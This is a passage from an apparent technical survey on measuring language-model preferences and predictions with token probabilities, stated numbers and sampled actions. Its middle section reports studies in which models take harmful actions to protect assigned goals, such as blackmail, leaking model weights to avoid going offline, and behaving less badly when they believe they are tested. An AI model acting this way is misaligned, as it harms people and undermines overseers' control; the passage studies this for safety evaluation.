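Researchers can also ask a model to write out the probabilities itself. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied choices among 300 US airports as destinations. In a pilot test, they compared this approach with repeated single choices, using Llama 3.3 70B and an imagined traveller leaving from Indianapolis. They asked the model 300 times to name a single destination, and about 20 times to give a probability for each destination in one reply.

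| Method | Temperature | Different destinations | Entropy (bits) | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choices | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Single choices | 1.0 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Stated probabilities | 0.2 | 35 | 3.97 | 58% |
| Stated probabilities | 1.0 | 34 | 4.25 | 46% |

At the lower temperature, every choice was Chicago O'Hare. At the higher one, 97% were O'Hare and 3% were Midway, Chicago's other airport. The stated probabilities covered about 35 destinations.

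Huang and colleagues did not measure token probabilities. They judged that scoring all 300 airports would take 300 to 900 runs of the model for each distribution, because an airport's code can span several tokens, and most commercial interfaces show only the few most likely tokens. At temperature 1, a model draws from its own token probabilities unless the provider alters them, so their samples suggest that scoring complete answers to the single-choice prompt would give O'Hare about 97% and leave very little for Denver or Atlanta. Log-probability scores would therefore match the repeated choices rather than the stated distribution. They could also rank the 298 airports that never came up in 300 draws, which sampling can't easily do.

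Huang and colleagues interpret the single choice as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs about all the options. The two prompts also set different tasks. The first is to name a destination, so a model that always gives the most likely one does well. The second is to estimate how likely each destination is, and 97% for O'Hare would poorly describe where people fly from Indianapolis. The stated probabilities are more widely spread, but the study had no record of real trips to test their accuracy against.

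The stated distributions also differed greatly between models. With the same prompts, the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave the same most likely destination for only 30% of 20 traveller profiles. Repeated requests to one model gave fairly stable top choices, so the difference was not just sampling noise. The stability of one model's distribution is no evidence that another model, or a population of travellers, would share it.

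## Conflicts between a goal and a harm: from answer probabilities to actions

A forced choice shows which option a model picks, but safety researchers also want to know whether that choice predicts what the model will do once it can act. In the simulations in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models with access to sensitive information sometimes did serious harm to protect a goal, for example by blackmailing an executive. Tests like these usually report one figure, the share of runs in which the model caused harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the same kind of conflict between a goal and a harm in eight formats, ranging from a one-letter question to a simulated mailbox.

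Each conflict pairs a goal with a harmful action that is the only way to achieve it, so the model must either do the harm or give up the goal. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms range from sending an outsider an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Combining every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts.

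### A margin and a count of outcomes

In the simplest format, the prompt states the goal and the harmful action and asks which of two outcomes the model prefers. Option A might be to perform the action and preserve the goal, and option B to refuse and go offline for ten minutes. The model answers with one letter. If $z_{\text{harm}}$ and $z_{\text{refuse}}$ are the logits of the two letters after prompt $x$, the margin is

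$$d(x) = z_{\text{harm}}(x) - z_{\text{refuse}}(x).$$

Both letters have the same softmax denominator, so the margin $d$ between their logits is also the difference between their log-probabilities. A positive margin means that the letter for the harmful option is more probable, and $\sigma(d)$ is that letter's share of the two letters' combined probability. Jaipersaud and Creager asked about each conflict in five wordings and both option orders, and averaged the ten margins.

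When the model writes a reply or uses tools, there are no two letters to compare. For most of these formats, the researchers sampled responses and had a judge model sort them into three outcomes. A response is harmful if the model chooses the specified harm, and a refusal if it rejects the harm and accepts the loss of the goal. Everything else is "neither", including asking someone else to decide, finding a safe alternative, or stopping without dealing with the conflict. With $L_R$, $L_C$ and $L_O$ for the shares of harmful, refusing and other responses,

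$$\underbrace{L_R}_{\text{harmful rate}} = \underbrace{(L_R + L_C)}_{\text{resolution rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{L_R}{L_R + L_C}}_{\text{harmful share}}.$$

Suppose two models each do harm in 5% of runs. In the other 95%, the first refuses and the second does neither, leaving the conflict unresolved. Both have the same harmful rate, the figure usually reported, because it counts unresolved runs in the total. *Mind the Gap* excluded such neutral answers when it ranked values. A forced choice always resolves the conflict, so the comparable figure from sampled responses is the harmful share, the fraction of resolved conflicts that end in harm. That share is 5% for the first model and 100% for the second.

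### Goal importance and harm severity

To test whether the margins were mostly noise, Jaipersaud and Creager checked whether something simple about the goals and harms could predict them. They first measured the goals and harms separately. They had the model compare every pair of goals on which would be worse to lose, and every pair of harms on which would be worse to perform. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers to score each goal and harm. On comparisons left out of the fit, the scores predicted the direction correctly for 92.7% of goal pairs and 96.0% of harm pairs.

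Next they tried to predict the margin for goal $i$ and harm $j$ from the goal's importance $G_i$ and the harm's severity $H_j$:

$$d_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j.$$

They fitted the three constants on some conflicts and tested the predictions on others. The table gives the held-out R-squared, which is the share of variation in the unseen margins that the predictions account for.

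| Prediction based on | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Goal importance alone | 0.234 |
| Harm severity alone | 0.302 |
| Both, added together | 0.558 |
| Both, plus the category of harm | 0.590 |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for every goal and every harm | 0.810 |
| Separate effects plus an interaction | 0.888 |

This is good evidence that the margins vary systematically. The two scales came from questions that never set a goal against a harm, yet together they explain more than half of the variation in 252 conflicts. The additive model did nearly as well when the researchers withheld every conflict involving a particular goal (0.544) or a particular harm (0.557).

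The small gain from harm categories suggests that safety training, which targets kinds of behavior such as deception and coercion, did not make models refuse those kinds of behavior however valuable the goal. If it had, whole categories would sit further toward refusal than their severity predicts, and the category terms would have helped more.

Giving each goal and harm its own effect raises the R-squared to 0.810, so much of the remaining variation comes from individual goals and harms. Some goals may matter more to the model when the alternative is doing harm than when it is losing another goal. The wording may also be responsible, because the researchers varied the question but described each goal and harm in only one way. A phrase that pushes the model toward refusal would then look like an effect of the harm itself.

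The effect of severity is probably not unique to this model. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more harmful, although many models still did badly in the severe ones.

### Averaging margins or averaging probabilities

Ten prompts per conflict give ten margins, and the result depends on whether we average the margins before or after converting them. Suppose a conflict has a margin of +6 when the harmful option comes first and −2 when it comes second.

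| | Harm listed first | Harm listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| Probability of the harmful letter | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.56 |

The average margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is 0.56. The two differ because $\sigma$ flattens out near 0 and 1. Raising the margin from 2 to 6 adds only 0.12 to the probability, while lowering it from 2 to −2 subtracts 0.76.

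The average probability means that the model will choose the harm 56% of the time if someone picks the option order at random. The average margin estimates how far the model leans toward the harm after a constant bonus for the first option cancels out, as with the survey questions asked in both orders. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore use average margins to study the structure of the conflicts and average probabilities to describe how often the model chooses harm.

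Where there is a right answer to check against, neither averaging probabilities nor averaging log-odds is always more accurate. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, had seven models judge whether images, some with accompanying text, were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. The probability of "unsafe" for a given input varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaging the 15 probabilities gave a lower log loss than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging the log-odds of repeated forecasts did not consistently beat averaging their probabilities.

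### From a letter to an action

To connect the margin with behavior, Jaipersaud and Creager added a second stage to the one-letter question. The model first answers A or B. A new message then tells it to act, and it must return one tool call that either carries out the harm in a fictional sandbox or declines. A fixed rule, not a judge model, classifies the call.

Either the model samples the letter in the transcript or the researchers insert it. Inserting it lets them observe what the model does after a choice it would almost never make. They ran the model 2,520 times with each inserted letter. The model took the harmful action in 2,483 runs after the harmful letter and in 71 runs after the refusing letter. Adjusting for wording and order, the researchers estimate the probability of harmful action at $q_1 = 0.981$ after a harmful choice and $q_0 = 0.034$ after a refusal.

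When the model samples its own letter at temperature $\tau$, it picks the harmful one with probability $\sigma(d/\tau)$. It can then reach a harmful action by choosing harm and following through, or by choosing refusal and reversing itself. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$P(\text{harmful action}) = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{\tau}\right).$$

For a margin of 2 nats at the experiment's temperature of 0.7, $d/\tau$ is 2.86 and the probability of choosing harm is 0.946. The probability of a harmful action is then $0.034 + 0.947 \times 0.946$, or about 0.93. With a margin of −2 nats, the model chooses harm 5.4% of the time and acts harmfully 8.5% of the time. More than a third of those harmful actions come from runs in which the model chose to refuse.

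The formula fits well. In 135 of the 252 conflicts the model nearly always chose the harm and carried it out, and in 62 it nearly always did neither. The exact shape of the curve matters for the 55 conflicts in between. Letting $q_0$ and $q_1$ vary with the margin, the type of goal and the type of harm improved the predictions only slightly.

The 3.4% estimate may be less reliable than the good overall fit suggests, because rare events have little effect on average accuracy. If most of the 71 reversals came from conflicts in which the model already leaned toward harm, 3.4% would be far too high for conflicts that it firmly refuses, which are where safety researchers most need accurate estimates of small probabilities.

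### The letter stays in view

The earlier letter is still in the transcript when the model acts. The prompt says that the model may reconsider, but a model that just acted on whatever letter was there would produce the same results. The results with inserted letters suggest that this is largely what happens. In more than half of the conflicts, the model almost always chose harm when no letter was inserted, yet after an inserted refusal it refused about 97% of the time across all conflicts. The inserted letter evidently overrode the leaning that the margin measures.

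The test therefore shows that the model acts consistently with a stated choice. The margin predicts the action because it predicts which letter the model will write. The test does not show how well the margin would predict the action if the model wrote no letter.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports a similar result for secret choices. When the sampler picked an option and the researcher placed it in the transcript, the model later preferred that option in about 99% of cases.

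A simple control is to hide the earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, then answered again after seeing advice that agreed, disagreed or was blank. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original answer and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it. Jaipersaud and Creager could hide the answer letter in the same way, or leave out the choice stage, and compare the rate of harmful action with $\sigma(d/\tau)$.

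An earlier answer doesn't always make the same answer more likely later. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on another question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model used for the conflicts, the inserted answer changed the probability of a later "Yes" by 0.07 on average, and it made the same answer more likely for only 20% of question pairs. The near-perfect follow-through in the two-stage test is therefore unlikely to come from a general tendency to repeat the previous answer. It probably depends on the action stage offering the same two options again.

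Models also don't act on their preferences when the preferred outcome is only a reward for doing another task well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

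The models could vary the quality of their writing, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful produced worse texts than promising nothing, so consequences sometimes affected the writing. But the models' rankings of outcomes did not predict which outcomes they would make an effort for.

### Adding a story and a tool

Jaipersaud and Creager next embedded 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios and asked for one letter again. The new margins followed the line

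$$d_{\text{story}} = -7.53 + 1.10\, d_{\text{plain}}.$$

The story moved the margins toward refusal by about 7.5 nats, which divides the odds of choosing harm by roughly 1,900. A conflict with a margin of +5 in the plain format has a predicted margin of −2.0 in the story, and the probability of the harmful letter drops from 0.99 to 0.12. The order of the conflicts changed much less. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.69, so about three in four pairs of conflicts would keep their order if the margins were roughly normally distributed. Researchers can therefore use the plain question to decide which conflicts to examine first, but not to estimate how often the model would choose the harm in a fuller setting.

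The researchers then kept the scenarios but asked the model for either a one-sentence description of its next action or a call to one of five tools. These prompts did not include any earlier letter.

| Response to the story | Resolution rate | Harmful share of resolved responses | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 1 (by construction) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
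| Tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |

Tool calls resolved the conflict slightly less often than free-text replies, but when they did, they were harmful far more often. The response format alone appears to nearly double the harmful rate, from 0.375 when the model answers with a letter to 0.738 when it makes a tool call.

The formats diverge widely in one conflict, where the goal is to avoid ten minutes offline and the harm is sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outsider.

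| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| One letter, no story | Harmful letter has probability 0.84 |
| One sampled letter, then an action | Harmful action in 24 of 30 runs |
| One letter after the story | Harmful letter has probability below 0.001 |
| Free text after the story | Harmful in 10 of 10 replies |
| Tool call after the story | Harmful in 10 of 10 calls |

The prompts for this conflict appear to differ in more than response format. The letter question explicitly labels the harm as a transfer of model weights to an unauthorized party, while the free-text prompt asks only what the model would do next. The story says that no external reviewer may receive the files, but the model has to infer that the action would break this rule. One of the ten replies proposes sending "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to the accreditation panel, with no sign that the model recognized this as a leak. The model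 may have refused the harm only when it was clearly labeled. Repeating the label at the end of the free-text and tool prompts would show whether the label or the format explains the difference.

Free text and tool calls also differ in more than output format, because the free-text prompt includes an explicit invitation to refuse or escalate, while the tool prompt offers those options only as status codes of a tool for ending the task.

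Similar gaps appear in other models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched harmful requests, in ordinary chat and with tools available. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B). These prompts also differed between the two settings, because the tool versions asked for specific tools by name. In both experiments, a refusal in words was a poor guarantee of a safe tool call, but neither experiment shows that the tool call itself caused the gap.

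### When the model has to find the conflict

The last three formats place the same 94 conflicts in a mailbox of eight messages. The model makes one tool call per turn and can read mail, take an action or end the task. In the easiest version, all the messages are open and a note names the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. The next version has no note, so the model has to work out the action from the messages. In the hardest version, which is closest to Anthropic's tests, the model must also find and open the relevant messages. Each version had 1,880 runs.

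| Version | Harmful | Refused | Neither | Harmful share of resolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages open, harmful action named | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 59.0% |
| Messages open | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Messages unopened | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% | 17.6% |

A test that reported only the harmful rate of 2.8% would make the model look safe. But the model refused in just 13% of runs, and 84% ended without a resolution. In one transcript from the model-weights conflict, the model lists its inbox, opens an unrelated message about documentation checks, concludes that no action is needed, and ends the task. It never reads the message warning that it will go offline. That run shows a lack of thoroughness but gives no evidence about how the model weighs goals against harms.

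A model that searched its mail more carefully might therefore do more harm even if its preferences stayed the same. The version with open messages, at 25.4%, gives a rough idea of how much more. "Neither" also covers runs that a developer would welcome, in which the model found a safe alternative or passed the decision to someone else. The logs record which messages the model opened, so researchers could separate these runs from those in which it missed the conflict.

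Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with Command R 7B, which had the lowest unsafe rate of their five models. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Unresolved runs explain only part of the fall in the harmful rate in the mailbox. From the easiest version to the hardest, that rate fell by a factor of 16, while the resolution rate fell by a factor of 4.9 and the harmful share of resolved runs by a factor of 3.4. The drop in the harmful share is less certain. It holds for these 94 conflicts, but the researchers' intervals included no change when they accounted for the sampling of goals and harms. The share for the hardest version also leaves out 25 conflicts that the model never resolved.

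The mailbox prompts include a statement that the organization and everyone in it are fictional, but the short stories do not. This difference may affect the comparison between them, since Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

### One model and an imperfect judge

All the results on the 252 conflicts come from one open model released in 2024. The definitions and formulas carry over to other models, but the numbers may not, so the shift of 7.5 nats and the follow-through rate of 98.1% need measuring again in each new model. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran ten frontier models through 35 similar scenarios and found that no two had the same pattern of vulnerabilities. Average rates of misalignment were 33.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 36.3% for Grok 4.20, and moderately low for the GPT models.

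The judge model adds error to every figure from the stories and the mailbox. One of the researchers labelled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 25. Agreement was lowest, at 6 of 10, in the version with open messages and no note. Three of the five disagreements were over threats. In these, the model had sent a polite request and the judge counted it as coercion, an error that inflates the harmful rate. The sample contained only three refusals, so it shows little about how well the judge recognizes them.

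Small rates are especially vulnerable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly leaves out. For harmful runs,

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate}).$$

If the judge detected 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, a true rate of harmful runs of 1% would appear as 2.9%, close to the 2.8% reported for the hardest mailbox version. The researcher and the judge agreed on all ten runs checked from that version, but ten runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%. Several hundred hand-labelled runs would be needed to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 3%.

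## Predicting shoppers' decisions: ranking and calibration against real outcomes

Unlike a preference, a prediction about a real event can be checked against what happened. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) used language models to predict what real shoppers did, such as whether they redeemed a coupon. The researchers, who work for a company called Amity Group, have a practical interest because retailers use such models both to choose who gets an offer and to explain the choice. Retailers often assume that asking for the explanation first doesn't make the prediction worse.

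### One model read in three ways

Each prompt describes a customer, the customer's purchase history and the offer. Kraisingkorn and colleagues then got a prediction from the same model in three ways:

- For the direct score, the prompt demands exactly YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES at the first token, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.
- For the rationale score, the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice. The researchers stop it there, add the same YES-or-NO instruction, and compute the same share.
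- For the stated number, the model writes its estimate of the likelihood, from 0 to 100, before giving any verdict.

The rationale score is also a token probability, so comparing it with the direct score shows how the written rationale affects the prediction. The comparison doesn't test whether log-probabilities outperform generated answers.

### Order and size

AUC measures whether the predictions put customers in the right order. If $p^+$ is the prediction for a randomly chosen customer who redeemed the offer and $p^-$ the prediction for one who didn't,

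$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. The Brier score measures whether the predictions work as probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between each prediction $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the customer redeemed and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone always scores 0.25. Suppose that one customer in five redeems a coupon, and that three models make these predictions:

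| Customer | Redeemed? | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ben | No | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chai | No | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dewi | No | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Eli | No | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AUC | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Model 1 ranks the customers perfectly, but it predicts that 76% of them will redeem a coupon when only 20% do. Its Brier score is far worse than that of Model 2, which doesn't distinguish between the customers at all. A shop could use Model 1 to decide who should get a single coupon, but not to estimate how many coupons to budget for.

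AUC resembles ranking accuracy, but it compares two customers, each with their own prompt, rather than two answers to the same prompt. If a model's log-odds for YES are too high by the same amount for every customer, AUC stays the same, but YES can score higher than NO for customers who should have got a NO.

### What a rationale does to the ranking

The direct score had the higher AUC in 12 of 13 comparisons. The differences ranged from −2.2 to +14.5 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUC. The table gives the direct score's lead for differently trained versions of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model.

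| Extra training | Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | Online vouchers, Southeast Asia | Grocery coupons, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Many kinds of customer decision, answer first | +1.5 | +8.4 | |
| Answers from invented personas | +9.5 | +14.5 | |
| Customer decisions, with a rationale before many answers | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |
| US coupon decisions, answer first | | | +3.0 |

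The two comparisons not in the table are less like the others. In one, the task was to predict how customers would respond when a shop dropped a product. After writing rationales, the model put all 380 cases in the same category, while the direct score from the same weights reached an AUC of 0.766. The other comparison used gpt-5.5, a commercial model whose interface gave the researchers no log-probabilities, so they could not score completions directly. They instead compared a number the model stated before an explanation, which had an AUC of 0.824, with one it stated afterward, which had an AUC of 0.810. This result fits the pattern but isn't evidence about direct scores. Without it, 11 of 12 comparisons fit the pattern.

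Kraisingkorn and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.003 for the result in 12 of 13 comparisons, but this assumes the comparisons are independent, and the same models and customers appear in several of them. The smallest differences could also be noise. The model trained on US coupons led by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.2. The leads of 8 points or more are harder to dismiss as noise.

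The AUC of a model trained to write rationales fell by 9 to 14 points when it wrote one before predicting. The researchers conclude that the gap grows with the amount of training on the task and with the mismatch between the formats used in training and at prediction time. The table only partly supports this, because the persona-trained model had the largest gap, and training on many decisions with the answer first gave a gap of 1.5 points on one task and 8.4 on another.

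The best single predictor of whether a customer will redeem a coupon is how often that customer redeemed coupons before. In the Southeast Asian coupon task, the rationale-trained model's direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with past redemption. When the model wrote a rationale first, the correlation fell to 0.31. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the redemption rate, and many instead gave a generic story about price-sensitive shoppers. An empty or neutral reasoning block barely changed the AUC, so it was the content of the rationales that lowered it. In a separate test on vouchers that changed only the order of answer and rationale, the AUC was 0.736 with the answer first and 0.649 with the rationale first.

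Where the researchers could fit gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional method for tabular data, the trees outperformed the language models. On the dropped products, the trees reached 0.838, compared with 0.766 for the best language model.

### Good order, bad probabilities

The direct score loses its advantage when the predictions are used as probabilities. These results are for the model trained on many kinds of decisions and tested on 2,000 cases from the Southeast Asian coupon task, in which 19.9% of customers redeemed their coupons.

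| Reading | AUC | Brier score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
| After a rationale | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Stated number | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

The direct score ranked customers slightly better than the alternatives, but its Brier score was nearly twice what a constant 50% would get. Most of the error is in the overall level. The Brier score splits into the squared difference between the average prediction and the actual rate, plus the variance of the individual errors:

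$$\text{Brier} = (\bar{p} - \bar{y})^2 + \text{Var}(p - y).$$

Here the first term is $(0.759 - 0.199)^2 \approx 0.314$, which leaves 0.155 for the second. The model strongly overestimated how often people use coupons, but its predictions still somewhat distinguished those who were more likely to use them.

The stated numbers cut the Brier score from 0.469 to 0.149 and ranked customers about as well. Predicting the overall rate of 19.9% for everyone would have scored 0.159, which is far better than the original score and only slightly worse than the stated numbers.

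Stated numbers also failed in other settings. When Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked what share of customers a shop would lose by dropping a product, a kind of quantity absent from the training data, their models gave nearly the same number every time. The model trained on US coupons already had a good Brier score of 0.104 using its direct score, and switching to the stated number lowered its AUC by 4.6 points without improving anything.

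A shop with past outcomes can calibrate the direct score without asking the model to state a probability. Platt scaling, a standard correction, fits two constants, $a$ and $b$, to those outcomes and predicts a probability of $\sigma(a + bd)$, where the margin $d$ is the log-probability of YES minus that of NO. The customers' ranking stays the same as long as $b$ is positive. With $a = -2.5$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, a margin of 2 nats becomes a probability of 18%, compared with 88% before correction.

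For preferences, there are no outcomes to fit $a$ and $b$ to. Even if a model's margins correctly ranked a set of questions by how firmly it holds each view, a margin of 2 nats would not mean that it holds a view with 88% confidence or would act on it 88% of the time. The sign of a margin is no more reliable, since an average prediction of 75.9% means that more than half the customers had a positive margin for YES, but four out of five did not redeem.

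The coupon task uses one-token answers, and for whole sentences the link between a score and a probability judgement can be weaker still. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) gave four Llama and Qwen models short scenarios and statements such as "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned". They asked for the probability as a number from 0 to 100 and separately computed the probability of the sentence's text. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. The stated numbers' correlation with perplexity ranged from −0.08 to −0.32, where a negative sign means agreement. At best, the text scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the stated numbers. The two measures clearly aren't interchangeable, but the comparison doesn't show which better measures what the model believes.

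### Predicting moves in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a larger test against real behaviour, using 120 pairs of base models and their post-trained versions. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The score was again the probability of one answer token, such as "accept", as a share of the total probability of the permitted answer tokens. The base model's scores correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

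The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage, because they still won about five to one when both models received the same plain text. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt told the models to predict what a participant had decided, so the post-trained models weren't simply treating the task as a request for good play.

The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in most comparisons in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes models towards behaviour that people approve of, so the models predict people well when they follow textbook strategies and badly once they retaliate or bear grudges. The one-shot results support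 this, since post-trained models were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium there, and so to what people chose.

Correlation, like AUC, does not depend on the overall level of the predictions, so adding 0.3 to all of a model's probabilities would not change its correlation with the outcomes. The 213 wins therefore show that base models were better at telling which decisions people would take, but not that their probabilities were right.

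The study also has some of the best evidence on candidate mass. Its standard prompt ended with the start of a data field for the model to complete, `{"decision": "`, and base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers. When Shapira and colleagues replaced this ending with a plain "Answer:" but kept the question and the game the same, the mass fell below 10%.

Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model had an average mass below 80%, or if neither model's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the decisions. This removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without these exclusions, base models still won by 380 comparisons to 100.

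Post-trained models could also put little probability on the permitted answers. In the persuasion game, Gemma 3 27B's mass on those answers fell from 0.92 before post-training to less than 0.01 after it. As on the multiple-choice tests, high mass didn't guarantee good answers. In bargaining, both versions of Llama 3.1 70B put nearly all their probability on the permitted answers, but the correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 for the base model and −0.27 for the post-trained one.

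### What post-training does to calibration

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that on questions from US medical licensing exams, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how preference training affected calibration, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

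Independent tests on open models consistently show that calibration worsens after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) scored six models' answer letters on MMLU exam questions before and after post-training. It measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

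| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Error, base | Error, post-trained | Error, post-trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
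| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The chat template added a little error, but most of the error came from the training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each possible answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. In all 18 combinations of model and prompt format, the stated percentage was worse calibrated than the probability of the word "true". This contradicts the coupon result and a well-known 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that post-trained models' stated probabilities are better calibrated than their token probabilities. Which measure is better calibrated seems to depend on the model and the task, so it has to be tested each time.

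Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models start out well calibrated. The training objective penalizes a model by the negative log-probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its top answers 70% but is right 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. A correction that simple is easy to learn, so a well-trained base model should already have made it. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimize other objectives, which don't create this pressure toward calibration.

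Their experiments fit the theory. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. In one family based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, did little harm to calibration, but adding DPO made the model clearly overconfident.

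The damage can also build up over several training stages. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared the distribution a prompt asked for with the distribution of the model's samples, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. For OLMo 2, this distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

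Post-training doesn't have to hurt calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's own token-level confidence as the reward and reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. But there is little reason to read a chat model's token probabilities as the chance that its answer is right unless a developer has trained the model for calibration and tested it.

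### Scores taken before the model has reasoned

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If $r$ is a reasoning text, the probability that such a model ends up saying YES is

$$P(\text{YES} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{YES} \mid x, r).$$

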